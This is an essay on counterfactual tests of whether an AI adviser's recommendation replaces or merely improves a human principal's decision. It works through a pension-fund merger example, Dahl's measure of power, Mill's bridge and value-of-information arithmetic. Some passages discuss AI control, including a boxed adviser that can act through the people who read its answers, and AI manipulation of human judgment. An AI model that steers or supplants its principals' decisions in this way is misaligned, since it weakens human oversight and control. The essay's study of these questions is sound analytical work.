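# Would the Principal Have Chosen Otherwise? Counterfactual Tests of Who Decides When an AI Advises

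## The principal, the adviser and the question of who decides

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a principal is the person whose decisions an obedient system carries out. Obedience is appealing because if a powerful system does only what its principal decides, human judgment still governs what happens, however capable the system becomes. An AI adviser gives the principal information, arguments or recommendations before the decision, and can do nothing further by itself. One person may well have both an obedient system and an AI adviser. If that person does whatever the adviser recommends, the obedient system carries out the adviser's judgment.

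A natural check on such an arrangement is to ask whether the principal would have chosen otherwise without the advice. Questions about what would have happened had something been different are called counterfactual. Philosophers have studied them closely because they seem to capture much of what people mean by a cause.

### What obedience leaves open

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a paper on AI systems that leave their principal able to correct them, describes agents that are "generally obedient" but careful. If ordered to kick a puppy, such an agent asks why the principal wants that. It removes a rusty nail from a garage wall only after checking that the principal could have it put back, and then reports what it did. This care begins once the agent has an order or a task. When the agent asks for the reasons behind an order, the principal may repeat reasons that came from the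 adviser.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. The paper observes that writers on "loss of control" usually mean losing control of the AI itself, though people can also lose control of the things they care about. An obedient AI helps a principal achieve goals, but a principal can have complete command of the AI that carries out an order and still have had little part in forming that order. For the high-level goals of companies and governments, the paper suggests confining AI to an advisory role, in which it supplies analysis and bodies such as management boards choose the goals. This is sensible, but a board that has only the AI's analysis to go by may still choose whatever goals the analysis favours.

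An older tradition in AI safety, "boxing", denies a system any means of acting except answering questions, on the ground that the person reading the answers is free to ignore them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, replies that this reasoning applies to a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. He also recalls a worry as old as boxing itself, that a persuasive adviser can act through the people who read its answers. An obedient system extends that reach. It can act but defers to the principal's judgment, so if the principal merely complies with the adviser, the adviser and the obedient system together both judge and act.

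### Mara's case

Mara heads a pension fund and must accept or reject a merger proposed by a larger fund. Before she decides, an AI adviser studies the papers and advises her. An obedient system then carries out her choice. If she accepts, it files the documents and transfers the assets, and if she rejects, it sends the refusal and closes the negotiations. Mara initially leans towards accepting because the joint fund would pay lower fees.

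Suppose the adviser recommends rejecting the merger and explains that the larger fund has estimated its pension debts from old life tables, though its members now live longer than those tables assume. Mara asks her actuary to check, and he confirms the gap. She weighs the extra debt against the savings on fees, decides the debt matters more, and rejects the merger. This is improvement, because the advice changes or confirms the choice and the principal still makes it.

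Now suppose the adviser sends the same report. It runs to forty pages, Mara has ten minutes, and the adviser has usually been right. She reads the word "reject" at the top, tells the obedient system to reject, and goes to her next meeting. If a trustee asked her that evening for her reasons, she could answer only that the adviser had recommended it. This is replacement: the adviser's judgment settles the choice in place of the principal's. (It is hardly a fanciful picture, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports chatbot users who hand over decisions and accept the output with little deliberation of their own.)

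The obedient system receives the same instruction in both cases and responds in the same way. No inspection of its conduct could tell the cases apart, because they differ only in how Mara came to give the order.

Replacement and improvement differ in who made the choice, not in how good the decision was. The merger is a bad deal in both versions, and Mara escapes it in both. A principal may benefit from replacement if the adviser is better at the job than she is, and may do badly out of improvement if she weighs sound information poorly. Whether it matters who chose when the outcome is the same is a separate question, though the reason for wanting an obedient system was that a human's judgment should govern.

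Designers who want improvement tend to describe it in similar terms. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI assistance in extended reality (virtual and augmented environments), includes an "Advisor" role in which the AI points out assumptions, compares possible futures and explains side effects, such as that skipping a meeting makes a project delay more likely. The user still selects and endorses the plan, and so "remains the author of the decision". This is a design aim, and a system could formally meet it even if its users skipped to the recommendation, as Mara did in the second version.

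Oberman gives the more everyday example of a driver with a navigation assistant. She may take the recommended turn because the assistant recommended it, or she may infer from the odd recommendation that there must be traffic ahead and work out a third route that nobody suggested. In the second case, the plan is still her own, even though the recommendation shaped what she did, perhaps decisively.

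Real working habits fall between these poles. Chin and colleagues describe a study by Randazzo and colleagues that grouped management consultants by how they worked with generative AI. Some probed and extended its output at every stage, others gave it selected subtasks and kept the judgment for themselves, and a last group delegated both the analysis and the evaluation. The last group worked fast, but their work lacked depth and they gained no new skills. These groups nearly match the distinction between improvement and replacement, but the study tracked how the consultants worked and what skills they gained, and a person can delegate most of the analysis and still knowingly make the final choice.

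Control comes in levels, and Chin and colleagues stress that an entity can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Even in the second version, Mara arguably decided to trust her adviser, as people trust doctors and lawyers without anyone saying that they have lost control of their lives. She may still decide whom the fund consults and what it is for, while the adviser decides about the merger. Asking "who decides?" without naming a decision can therefore cause confusion.

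A Delaware lawsuit shows how complicated this question can be in practice. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought a studio, Unknown Worlds, and owed up to $250 million more if the studio's sales were high enough. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the judge's opinion in the case, recounts that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, came to regret the deal and explored ways out, including firing the studio's leaders. A colleague warned him that firing them would probably not remove the debt and might bring a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which first replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel but later produced a strategy in case negotiations failed. Its steps included locking down the rights to publish the studio's next game and preparing materials for a legal defence. "Over the next month, Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations," Will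 writes.

CNA's *US court rules against S Korean gaming company* called the result a takeover plan "hatched by ChatGPT". According to the opinion, however, Kim wanted to escape the payment before he consulted the chatbot, though much of the method came from ChatGPT. It is harder to say how much he weighed each step before adopting it, and he admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats. Will did not need to settle the point, because the case depended on whether Krafton had broken its contract. She found that it had and ordered the studio's head reinstated; the parties later settled, as Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*. According to Fortune (2026), she did remark that executives should exercise independent human judgment and not outsource good-faith decisions to an AI. To apply that standard, a court would need some way to tell whether an executive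 had exercised independent judgment or outsourced the decision.

### The "but for" question

Most people already judge whether something made a difference by asking what would have happened without it. Suppose Mara's alarm rang and she caught her train. Without the alarm, she would have overslept and missed it. The alarm made a difference to whether she caught the train, but her blue coat did not, because she would also have caught it in a grey one. Lawyers apply the same test when they ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act.

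Philosophers call the relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that one event would not have happened without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and credits the best-known theory to David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference". Lewis evaluated such claims by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. "Without c, e would not have happened" is true, roughly, if some world with neither c nor e is closer to the actual world than any world with e but not c. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. To imagine the egg uncracked, we change a small thing just before eight and let events follow the usual laws, and there is no fried egg. A world in which Gretta doesn't crack the egg but it still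 ends up frying in the pan, with its broken shell in the bin, would require several violations of those laws.

The definition holds the past fixed, which matters for advice. Someone might reason that the adviser would have recommended accepting the merger only if the larger fund's figures had been sound, and that the merger would then have been a good one. Lewis called this "backtracking" and ruled it out. The correct counterfactual keeps the faulty life tables as they were and changes only the advice.

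The definition also requires two distinct events. Nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "Larry" does not cause writing "rr", because the second is part of the first. If Mara had set the adviser's output to take effect automatically, she would have made no decision about this merger distinct from the advice, so the question would not apply.

Human choices may also involve chance, and Mara might decide either way on a given morning. For such cases Lewis loosened the definition, so that one event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. He left "much" vague, which is tolerable in philosophy but awkward for anyone who must judge a particular decision.

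Lewis took dependence to be enough for causation. He did not think causation always requires it.

### The without-advice test

A little notation makes it easier to see what the test looks at. Let A stand for the advice, which may recommend accepting or rejecting or may be absent. Let J stand for Mara's own assessment, meaning what she herself concludes from the facts and arguments she has considered. Let D stand for her decision. Then

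D = f(A, J)

where f is the rule by which the advice and her assessment together fix the decision. If Mara acts on her own conclusion, the rule is D = J. The advice can still affect D by changing J, as it did when the life tables turned her from accepting to rejecting. If she does what the adviser recommends whatever she thinks herself, the rule is D = A. In the hurried version A was "reject" and J was still "accept", her first leaning, which she never revisited, and D came out as "reject" because J had no say in it.

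Under the without-advice test, the advice replaced the principal's judgment if and only if the principal would have chosen otherwise without the advice. The test compares the actual D with the decision Mara would have reached had A been absent, letting J take whatever value it would then have had. Defining "absent" needs some care, since silence and the opposite advice are different counterfactuals.

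Much of the test's appeal is that it compares only two decisions, the one Mara made and the one she would have made in the counterfactual case. Neither J nor f appears in the comparison, so an auditor who knew both decisions could reach a verdict without a theory of Mara's mind. The auditor would not need an account of what weighing a reason involves, or a way to observe whether she did it.

The test is also simple enough for a trustee or a judge to apply, and it concerns the decision actually taken, whereas a survey of Mara's habits would show only a tendency. In the Krafton affair, one can apply it separately to each of the company's actions. Kim was considering dismissals before he opened ChatGPT, so he might have dismissed the studio's leaders without it. But he followed the chatbot's suggestion in forming the internal task force that pursued the takeover, so the case for dependence is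 much stronger there.

A test of this kind can wrongly classify advice that improved the principal's decision as having replaced it, even though the principal remained in charge. It can also fail to detect a replacement when the adviser's judgment settled the matter.

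## What the test asks, and what counts as "without the advice"

An exact statement of the without-advice test has to let the advice alter Mara's own assessment as well as her decision. Write J(a) for the assessment she would reach if she received advice a, and D(a) for the decision she would then make. The rule from before becomes

D(a) = f(a, J(a))

Mara in fact received the advice "reject". Let ∅ stand for the absence of advice. Under the without-advice test, the adviser decided if and only if

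D(reject) ≠ D(∅)

The rest of Mara's situation, including her deadline and her first leaning, stays the same. We know the left-hand side because she rejected the merger. The right-hand side has no definite value until someone describes the morning without the advice, and there are several ways to describe it.

Counterfactuals in general are loose in this way. A match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it where there was no oxygen, so a true counterfactual can become false when its "if" clause gains a detail. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, compares ignoring this to reasoning that, because the closest town has no bank, the closest town with a restaurant has no bank either. In the same way, it may be true that Mara would have accepted without the advice, and also true that she would have rejected without the advice but with a second adviser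 available. Collins notes that the context often tells listeners which situation a speaker has in mind, but a trustee who wants a verdict on Mara can't rely on context to settle it.

### Five baselines for one decision

In the hurried version of the merger decision, Mara read only the word "reject" at the top of the forty-page report. Assuming she had to answer that day, here is what she would have done under each of five baselines.

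| Baseline | What happens instead | Mara's choice | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The adviser is out of service and Mara knows it. She follows her first leaning. | Accept | The adviser decided |
| The opposite recommendation | The same report arrives with "accept" at the top, and she does as it recommends. | Accept | The adviser decided |
| Another competent adviser | A different system reads the same papers, flags the old life tables and recommends rejecting. She does as it recommends. | Reject | The adviser did not decide |
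| The same facts without a recommendation | The forty pages arrive with nothing at the top. She gets through the part on fees and never reaches the life tables. | Accept | The adviser decided |
| A Mara who never used an adviser | She still sends every merger to her actuary, as she did years ago, and he finds the gap. | Reject | The adviser did not decide |

Every row concerns the same decision, which is a replacement. A baseline that clears the adviser is therefore either wrong or suited to a different question.

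Comparing the advice with silence measures the whole difference the advice made, including its facts, arguments and recommendation. Silence is hard to imagine correctly because people can draw conclusions from it. If the adviser usually flags bad mergers, Mara might take its silence as clearance and accept more confidently than if she had no adviser at all. That is why the adviser in the table is out of service and Mara knows it. David Lewis's rule for supposing a cause absent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no fragment or approximation left behind.

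Comparing Mara's choice with the one she would have made under the opposite recommendation measures how closely she follows the adviser. When hurried, she would have followed either recommendation, which is a striking result. But this baseline compares one piece of advice with another, not with no advice. Suppose Mara already leaned towards rejecting. She would have rejected without any advice, yet a recommendation to accept might have changed her mind. The comparison would then show that the adviser could have changed her choice, but the trustee wanted to know whether it did.

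Swapping in another competent adviser isolates what is peculiar to this one, such as its errors or slant. A fund choosing between suppliers needs that information, but it is nearly useless for determining who decides. Good advisers agree about clear cases, so someone who obeyed whichever adviser she had would pass the test in all of them.

If Mara gets the same facts without a recommendation, the comparison measures the effect of the recommendation alone. This is an attractive baseline. If she would have reached the same choice from the facts, her own weighing was enough to produce it. (In practice facts and recommendation can be hard to split, since the order of the paragraphs may amount to a recommendation.)

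One baseline is a Mara who never used an adviser. Comparing her with the real Mara measures the effect of having an adviser at all, including the loss of skills and habits. The two grow less alike with every year of advice. This baseline also departs from the rule of holding the past fixed, because it tests Mara's adoption of the adviser years ago rather than her reading of this morning's report.

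### Choosing the baseline

The same difficulty arises with ordinary causes. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill, because she is allergic to coconut. The theft caused her illness if the alternative was leaving the shop empty-handed or stealing a Bath bun, but not if the alternative was paying for the cake. Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim is incomplete without its alternative. The encyclopedia's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives one form that includes it, based on work by Christopher Hitchcock: "c rather than c* causes e". On this view the five verdicts on Mara don't contradict one another. Getting "reject" rather than silence made her reject, but getting "reject" from this adviser rather than from another one did not.

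A trustee can't always avoid choosing among the alternatives by considering them all at once. *Causation and contrast classes*, a philosophy paper, allows a cause to be compared with a whole class of alternatives, but finds causation well defined only when all of them, or none, are related to a different outcome in the right way. Mara's five alternatives don't meet this condition because they split three to two.

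It also doesn't help to ask whether *some* alternative would have changed the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines dependence this way in causal models, which represent a situation by variables and equations. One variable depends on another if some different value of the second would have changed the first. By that standard, almost every decision Mara makes depends on her adviser, because it could nearly always have told her something that would have changed her mind, such as that the police had just arrested the larger fund's directors.

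Someone therefore has to choose among the five. For the question of who decides, silence seems the best choice, though only slightly better than giving Mara the same facts without a recommendation. With silence, we consider what the Mara who actually holds the office, with what she knew and wanted that morning, would have done by herself. We also have less to invent, since we don't have to make up what a rival adviser would have said or imagine a different life for Mara.

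The main reason, though, is that an adviser can determine a choice without recommending anything. Suppose the report had described the larger fund's pension debts at length, left out the savings on fees and made no recommendation. Mara reads it closely and rejects the proposal. The facts-only baseline removes only the recommendation, and here there is none, so her choice stays the same and the adviser passes the test. Compared with silence, her choice changes, which is a reason to examine what the report left out.

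The best objection to using silence as the baseline is that it removes the facts along with the advice. Even the unhurried Mara, who rejected the merger for her own reasons, would have accepted it if the adviser had said nothing, because nobody would have told her about the life tables. By this test, the adviser would have made the decision, even though Mara did. The facts-only baseline gets this case right.

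A defender of silence can reply that false alarms are better than misses when checking an adviser, because after a false alarm a trustee asks Mara for her reasons and hears good ones, whereas nobody looks into a miss. This is fair if false alarms are rare enough for someone to look into each one, but they won't be rare with a good adviser, who often tells Mara things she didn't know.

### An older form of the test

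The political scientist Robert Dahl used a similar test to define power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, since they would have done so anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn, where most of it ordinarily goes straight on, does have power. Dahl proposed measuring one person's power over another by how far the first, A, can bring the second, B, to act in ways "B would not otherwise" have acted. If A is the adviser and B is Mara, "otherwise" means "without the advice", so the test depends on what that phrase covers.

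Dahl faced the problem of the baseline when he tried to measure power in the United States Senate. In his model, a senator can work for a measure before the vote, work against it or do nothing. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the Senate passes the measure in these three cases, in that order. The senator's power is p₁ − p₃ when he supports a measure and p₃ − p₂ when he opposes it. Both differences compare action with inaction, which is the baseline of silence.

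Dahl and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 senators by their influence from 1946 to 1954, using roll-call votes, the available records. These show who voted for and against, but not who did nothing beforehand. When Dahl added his two measures together, p₃ cancelled out and left p₁ − p₂, which could be estimated from the votes. In effect, he compared support with opposition instead of with silence, because the records didn't show silence. An auditor working from an AI adviser's logs would have much the same problem, since logs record what the adviser recommended and contain little about mornings when Mara had no advice.

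One of Dahl's examples resembles the arrangement of principal, adviser and obedient system. Whenever the president of the XYZ Corporation announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once, but it turns out that the head of the sales department first proposed every one of those policies to him. Dahl used the case to argue that anyone studying power must find out who took a position first. That is good advice, but the order of events doesn't settle who decides, because the president may have examined each proposal closely and turned down a dozen others.

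Dahl's notion of power is wider than replacement. *Misinterpreting Dahl on power*, a defence of him against his critics, points out that his concept doesn't require compulsion or imply anything about B's preferences. Rainer Forst's later definition, which *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* examines, counts as power the capacity to motivate people to think or do what they otherwise would not have, and it includes influence on the reasons they recognise. On either definition, an adviser who convinces Mara with a sound argument has power over her. That may suit political scientists, who want to register influence of every kind, but a trustee asking whether Mara still makes the fund's decisions needs a narrower notion.

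### Coincidence and anticipation

People often do what someone else wants without being influenced by them. A measure that only counts agreement will record this as power, and Dahl saw that his own roll-call measure could make this error. He described a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position and votes as he guesses the majority will vote. If he always guessed right, he would rank highest, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Dahl also described a "satellite", who always follows one powerful colleague and so ranks as high as that colleague.

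An AI adviser could be a chameleon too, predicting what Mara was about to do and recommending that. The fund's records would then show her following its advice every time. A comparison with silence correctly attributes the decisions to Mara, because she would have made the same choices with the adviser switched off.

The test is harder to apply when people act on what they expect someone to want. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out what they take to be his wishes before he says a word. The usual test is to remove his order and see whether anything changes, but he gave no order. Abizadeh considers this an especially enviable kind of power, and argues more generally that people can exercise power even when the outcome would have come about without their actions. He disagrees with Brian Barry and Keith Dowding,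 who consider people lucky when they get what they want without intervening. Dowding calls the advantage that social structures give such people "systematic luck".

Mara's office could work like the godfather's. Suppose she has learned that the adviser always recommends against funds with old life tables. She notices the tables herself and rejects the merger before the report arrives, because she knows what it will recommend and would not go against it. She would have rejected the merger even without the report. The adviser's standard still settled the choice, whether we call that power or luck, but we can't detect this by comparing her choice with what she would have done had the adviser been silent. We would also have to remove her expectations about the adviser, which leads back towards a comparison with a Mara who never used one. This counts against silence as a baseline, and I know of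 no tidy way to remove only the expectations.

The test can also be met when the adviser plainly did not get its way. Abizadeh mentions a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by a thief who would otherwise have left him alone. The man helped to cause the robbery but exercised no power. Dahl imagined asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which led the son to go swimming, and called this negative power. If Mara distrusted her adviser and rejected the merger *because* it recommended accepting, she would have chosen differently without the advice, so under the test the adviser decided. Besides D(a) ≠ D(∅), the test should require that D(a) match the recommendation.

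### From a verdict to a chance

So far D(∅) has been a single definite choice. But Mara may have been undecided that morning, and then we can only say how likely she was to reject. Dahl defined power in terms of probability for this reason. In his example, a student named Jones has about a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves that chance unchanged, but a threat to fail Jones raises it to 0.99. The amount of power is the probability with the act minus the probability without it, which is zero for the request and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the threat.

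To apply this to Mara with invented figures, suppose the chance that she rejects is 0.9 if the adviser recommends rejecting, 0.3 if it is silent and 0.05 if it recommends accepting. The advice to reject raises that chance by 0.6 compared with silence and by 0.85 compared with the opposite recommendation, so the choice of baseline matters as much as before.

Barry's terms fit these figures well. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. If we treat the recommended outcome as what the adviser wants, its luck is 0.3 and its decisiveness is 0.6. Coincidence is then no longer an objection to the measure, because it is counted separately as luck.

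The figures don't establish whether the advice changed Mara's decision on the merger she actually rejected. Suppose there are a hundred mornings that look the same to any observer, and the advice never leads her to accept when she would otherwise have rejected. On 30 of them she would reject without the advice, on 60 she rejects only because of the advice, and on 10 she accepts regardless of the advice. The advice made the difference on 60 of the 90 mornings when she rejects, so the chance that it did so this time is two in three. That is how sure the trustee can be, and it doesn't mean that the adviser made two thirds of the decision.

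Perhaps, instead, Mara's choice was entirely a matter of chance, and there is no fact about what she would have done if the AI had said nothing. Then the only fact is the difference in probability. Lewis's looser definition for chancy events, which relies on the vague word "much", surely covers a drop from 0.9 to 0.3. It may or may not cover a drop from 0.9 to 0.7, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

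The difference can mislead even as a measure of degree. If, over a hundred mornings, the advice turned Mara towards rejecting on 20 and away from it on another 20, the effects would cancel and the difference would be zero. Dahl treated zero as the absence of power, but this adviser would have changed 40 decisions. The difference also depends on which decisions we group together. Dahl criticised a study of a Southern city for asking who its leaders were without separating taxes from schools or new industry, since different people might have been powerful in each. Mara may follow her adviser closely on mergers and hardly at all on staff pay, and an average over both would misstate its influence on each.

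A probability therefore suits a pattern of decisions better than a single one. The trustees could estimate how far the adviser sways the fund's merger decisions, for instance by withholding its advice at random, and respond by giving Mara more time or a second opinion. But if a pensioner asked them who turned down this particular merger, they could not answer with a probability of 0.6.

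## Why good advice changes decisions without taking them over

If the without-advice test uses silence as its baseline, it wrongly implies that the adviser decided for the unhurried Mara, who rejected the merger for her own reasons. The error lies somewhere between "the advice changed her choice" and "the adviser made her choice", and setting out the reasoning in steps helps to locate it.

### From a changed choice to a replaced chooser

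1. Mara rejected the merger, and without the advice she would have accepted it.
2. Therefore the advice changed her choice.
3. Whatever changes a choice makes it.
4. Therefore the adviser, through its advice, made her choice.
5. Only one party can make a choice.
6. Therefore the adviser made the choice in place of Mara, which is replacement.

We have assumed that Mara would have chosen differently without the advice, though this may be hard to establish for a real decision. It follows that the advice changed her choice, since on Lewis's theory such dependence is enough for causation. The argument also assumes that only one party can make a choice, which is open to question because couples buy houses together. Dropping that assumption would lead to the weaker conclusion that Mara and the adviser made the choice jointly, which still gives too much credit to an adviser that pointed out a fact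 and left the weighing to her.

The false premise is that anyone whose actions change a choice makes that choice. Mara's decision also depended on her actuary, because she would have accepted the merger if he had found no gap, and on the larger fund's accountants, who could have used newer tables. If only one party can make a choice, the premise implies that the adviser, the actuary and the accountants each made this one alone, which is impossible. If several parties can share in making it, then countless strangers share in every decision anyone makes, and saying that the adviser helped make this one is a weak accusation.

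The premise that whatever changes a choice makes that choice sounds better than it is because of how people talk. They say "the fees decided it" when they mean that someone weighed the fees and chose differently because of them. The test doesn't show whether the advice changed Mara's own assessment or only her decision, since D(reject) ≠ D(∅) in both cases. It is plausible that whatever changes a choice without going through the chooser's own assessment makes that choice. But an auditor who knows only that the choice changed can't apply this narrower premise, and would have to trace how the advice reached the decision.

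### Mill's bridge

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. Suppose a passer-by calls out that the planks are rotten, and the man looks at them and turns back. Suppose instead that the passer-by grabs his coat and pulls him back. In both versions he would have crossed if the passer-by had done nothing, so his staying off the bridge depends equally on the warning and on the pull. But he decides not to cross only when he is warned. When he is pulled back, he still intends to cross but can't, much as the hurried Mara still leaned towards accepting when her instruction to reject went out.

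Mill allowed the passer-by to pull the man back if there was no time to warn him. He thought this did not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". When the danger is not certain, Mill held that the passer-by should only warn him, since only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A doctor on the way to a patient might well choose to cross. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. Mergers nearly always belong with the uncertain dangers, because how badly the fund needs lower fees is for Mara to judge.

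Mill approves of the passer-by stopping the man, but it was the passer-by who decided that he should stop. The man got what he wanted because the passer-by judged correctly. Replacement can therefore be the right thing to do, so a test for it shouldn't also be treated as a test of whether anyone was wronged.

A shout of "Stop!" with no explanation falls between warning the man and physically stopping him, since he freezes before he knows why. This is closest to the case of Mara, who was in a hurry and acted on one word without being forced. Such a shout can be innocent. Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, mentions a passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident and does nothing wrong. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) looks for what separates manipulation from legitimate influence and finds that the usual criteria catch too much or too little. Some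 writers define manipulation as hidden influence, but the smell of cookies in a kitchen can manipulate house buyers even when they know exactly why the estate agent put it there. Others define it as influence that bypasses deliberation, but people constantly accept the word of a credible source at face value, and this is rarely manipulation.

Klenk's own proposal is that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the influencer chose that means. By this standard, an honest adviser that wrote forty pages to set out its reasons would not be manipulative. But the standard applies to what the adviser did, not to how Mara used the advice. If she read only the word at the top, she would not have made the choice, even though nobody had manipulated her.

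### What free information is worth

Advice can change a choice without making it. In fact, free information has value to a decision-maker only if some possible message would change the choice.

The proof needs a definition of worth. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the facts are θ, and let s be the message that arrives. Without a message, the best a decision-maker can do is pick the action with the highest expected payoff, which we can call a₀. With a message, she can pick the best action for whatever message she gets. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a text for economics students, defines the value of the information as the difference between the two expected payoffs:

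V = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The outer expectation averages over the messages that might arrive. Averaging the payoff that a₀ is expected to have after each message gives back the payoff it was expected to have before any message, so we can move the subtraction inside:

V = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] − E[u(a₀, θ) | s] ]

For each message, the difference in the brackets is how much better the best action is than a₀. It can't be negative, because a₀ is still available. If a₀ remains the best action after every message, all the differences are zero and V = 0. So if V is greater than zero, a decision-maker who picks the best action would abandon a₀ after at least one possible message. A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, states the same result: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

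The proof also shows that, with silence as the baseline, only messages that fail the without-advice test contribute to V. These are exactly the messages that move the decision-maker away from a₀, so the test counts the decision-maker as replaced after each one.

### Mara's merger in numbers

Suppose the merger gains the fund 10 million if it is sound and loses 10 million if it isn't, and rejecting it gains and loses nothing. Before getting any advice, Mara puts the chance that it is sound at 0.6. Accepting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 million on average, so she leans towards accepting.

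The adviser now offers a report that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the merger is sound. An unfavourable report reaches her in 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 of cases. The chance that the merger is sound then falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and she rejects it because accepting would lose about 4.5 million on average. In the other 56% of cases the report is favourable, the chance that the merger is sound rises to about 0.86, and she accepts with an expected gain of about 7.1 million. Over all cases, the report doubles her expected gain from 2 million to 0.56 × 7.14 = 4 million.

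The 56% of reports that are favourable leave her choice unchanged, so she gains nothing from them. The whole improvement of 2 million comes from the 44% that change her choice (0.44 × 4.55 = 2), and these are the cases that count against the adviser under the without-advice test. She still has reason to open every report, because she can't know in advance which kind it will be.

A report that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing to her. An unfavourable one lowers the chance that the merger is sound from 0.6 to about 0.55, and accepting is still worth about 1 million, so she accepts whether the report is favourable or not. In this example, a report has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth anything. The adviser with the worthless report passes the test on every merger, while the adviser with the good one fails it on 44 mergers in a hundred.

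Advice can change someone's beliefs, then, without improving her decision. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows this with reliable sources. Someone who thinks two possibilities equally likely consults a source that is right three times in four, then a second, independent source that is just as reliable. If the second agrees with the first, she does what she was already going to do. If it disagrees, she is back to even odds and has no reason to switch. So the second opinion is informative but doesn't improve her decision. An adviser that reports to Mara after an equally good actuary may be in the same position, and passing the test every time would mean only that she didn't need it.

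All this assumes that the decision-maker makes the best use of what she learns. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, the value of a signal can't be negative if people use it optimally, because they can ignore it, but real people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. The hurried Mara, who does whatever the top word tells her, gives it all the weight. This is how she compares with a Mara who weighs each report:

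| Adviser is right | Mara weighs the report | Mara obeys the top word |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | Choice changes in 44% of cases, expected gain 4 million | Choice changes in 44% of cases, expected gain 4 million |
| 55% of the time | Choice never changes, expected gain 2 million | Choice changes in 49% of cases, expected gain 1.5 million |

With the good adviser, the two Maras make the same choice on every merger, so counting changed decisions can't distinguish the Mara whose judgment the advice improves from the one whose judgment it replaces. With the poor adviser, a changed choice is a sign of replacement, because a Mara who weighed the report properly would never have changed her mind. A defender of the test could therefore keep dependence on the advice as evidence of replacement, but only when the advice was too weak to justify the change. A trustee would then have to know how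 reliable the adviser is and what Mara thought beforehand, whereas the test was attractive because it required so little information.

Comparing Mara's choice with the one she would have made from the same facts without a recommendation doesn't help much. That baseline works for the life tables, because the useful part of the advice was a fact she could check. In the numerical example, the useful part is the recommendation itself, which counts as evidence because the adviser has been right so often. If Mara sets that record against her own leaning and decides to follow the adviser, she has weighed the evidence she had, but the baseline would still count her as replaced.

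### Advisers that advise only when it helps

The same result follows from work on AI systems that advise experts such as radiologists. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) study experts who judge a case before receiving the system's recommendation. They note that advice can improve the expert's judgment only by contradicting it, and they account for the time experts take to reconcile a contradicting recommendation with their own view. If each unfavourable report took up 1 million worth of Mara's attention, the report that is right 80% of the time would still be worth 2 − 0.44 = 1.56 million. One that is right 61% of the time, and worth only 0.1 million before subtracting the value of her attention, would leave her worse off.

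One proposed remedy is an adviser that withholds its advice unless the predicted loss is lower with the advice than without it. Advice that agrees with the expert can't lower the loss, so the prototype, TeamRules, gives advice only when it disagrees. Every recommendation the expert accepts therefore changes a decision. The without-advice test would count all of these changes as replacement, but it would pass an adviser that always repeated the expert's first opinion.

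A test that counts every changed decision as replacing the principal therefore rules out the advice worth having. A supporter of the test may want to revise it to count only some changes.

### Capping the number of changes

A trustee might limit how many choices advice can change, on the theory that an adviser who changes too many has taken over. Researchers already measure something like this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "switch fraction", the rate at which people drop their initial answer and adopt the AI's. The paper presents this as a description of what people do, and appropriate reliance as harder to measure.

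A 22% cap on the share of decisions that advice may change would let Mara act on only half of the unfavourable reports. She would gain 1 million from the advice instead of 2, and would knowingly accept mergers that were probably unsound. A higher cap would cost her less, but no single cap suits everyone, because the share of decisions that should change depends on how often the principal would have been wrong alone. A perfect report would change 40% of Mara's choices, since she leans towards accepting and 40% of such mergers are unsound. For a beginner whose first leanings were wrong 70% of the time, it would change 70%.

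The cap also weights all decisions equally. If Mara makes two hundred decisions a year and obeys her adviser only on the merger, the switch fraction is half a percent, even though the adviser made her most important decision.

### Requiring a better choice

Perhaps a change should count as replacement only if it makes the choice worse. Studies of reliance often use a similar standard, under which people rely on advice appropriately if they follow it when it helps and otherwise keep to their own judgment.

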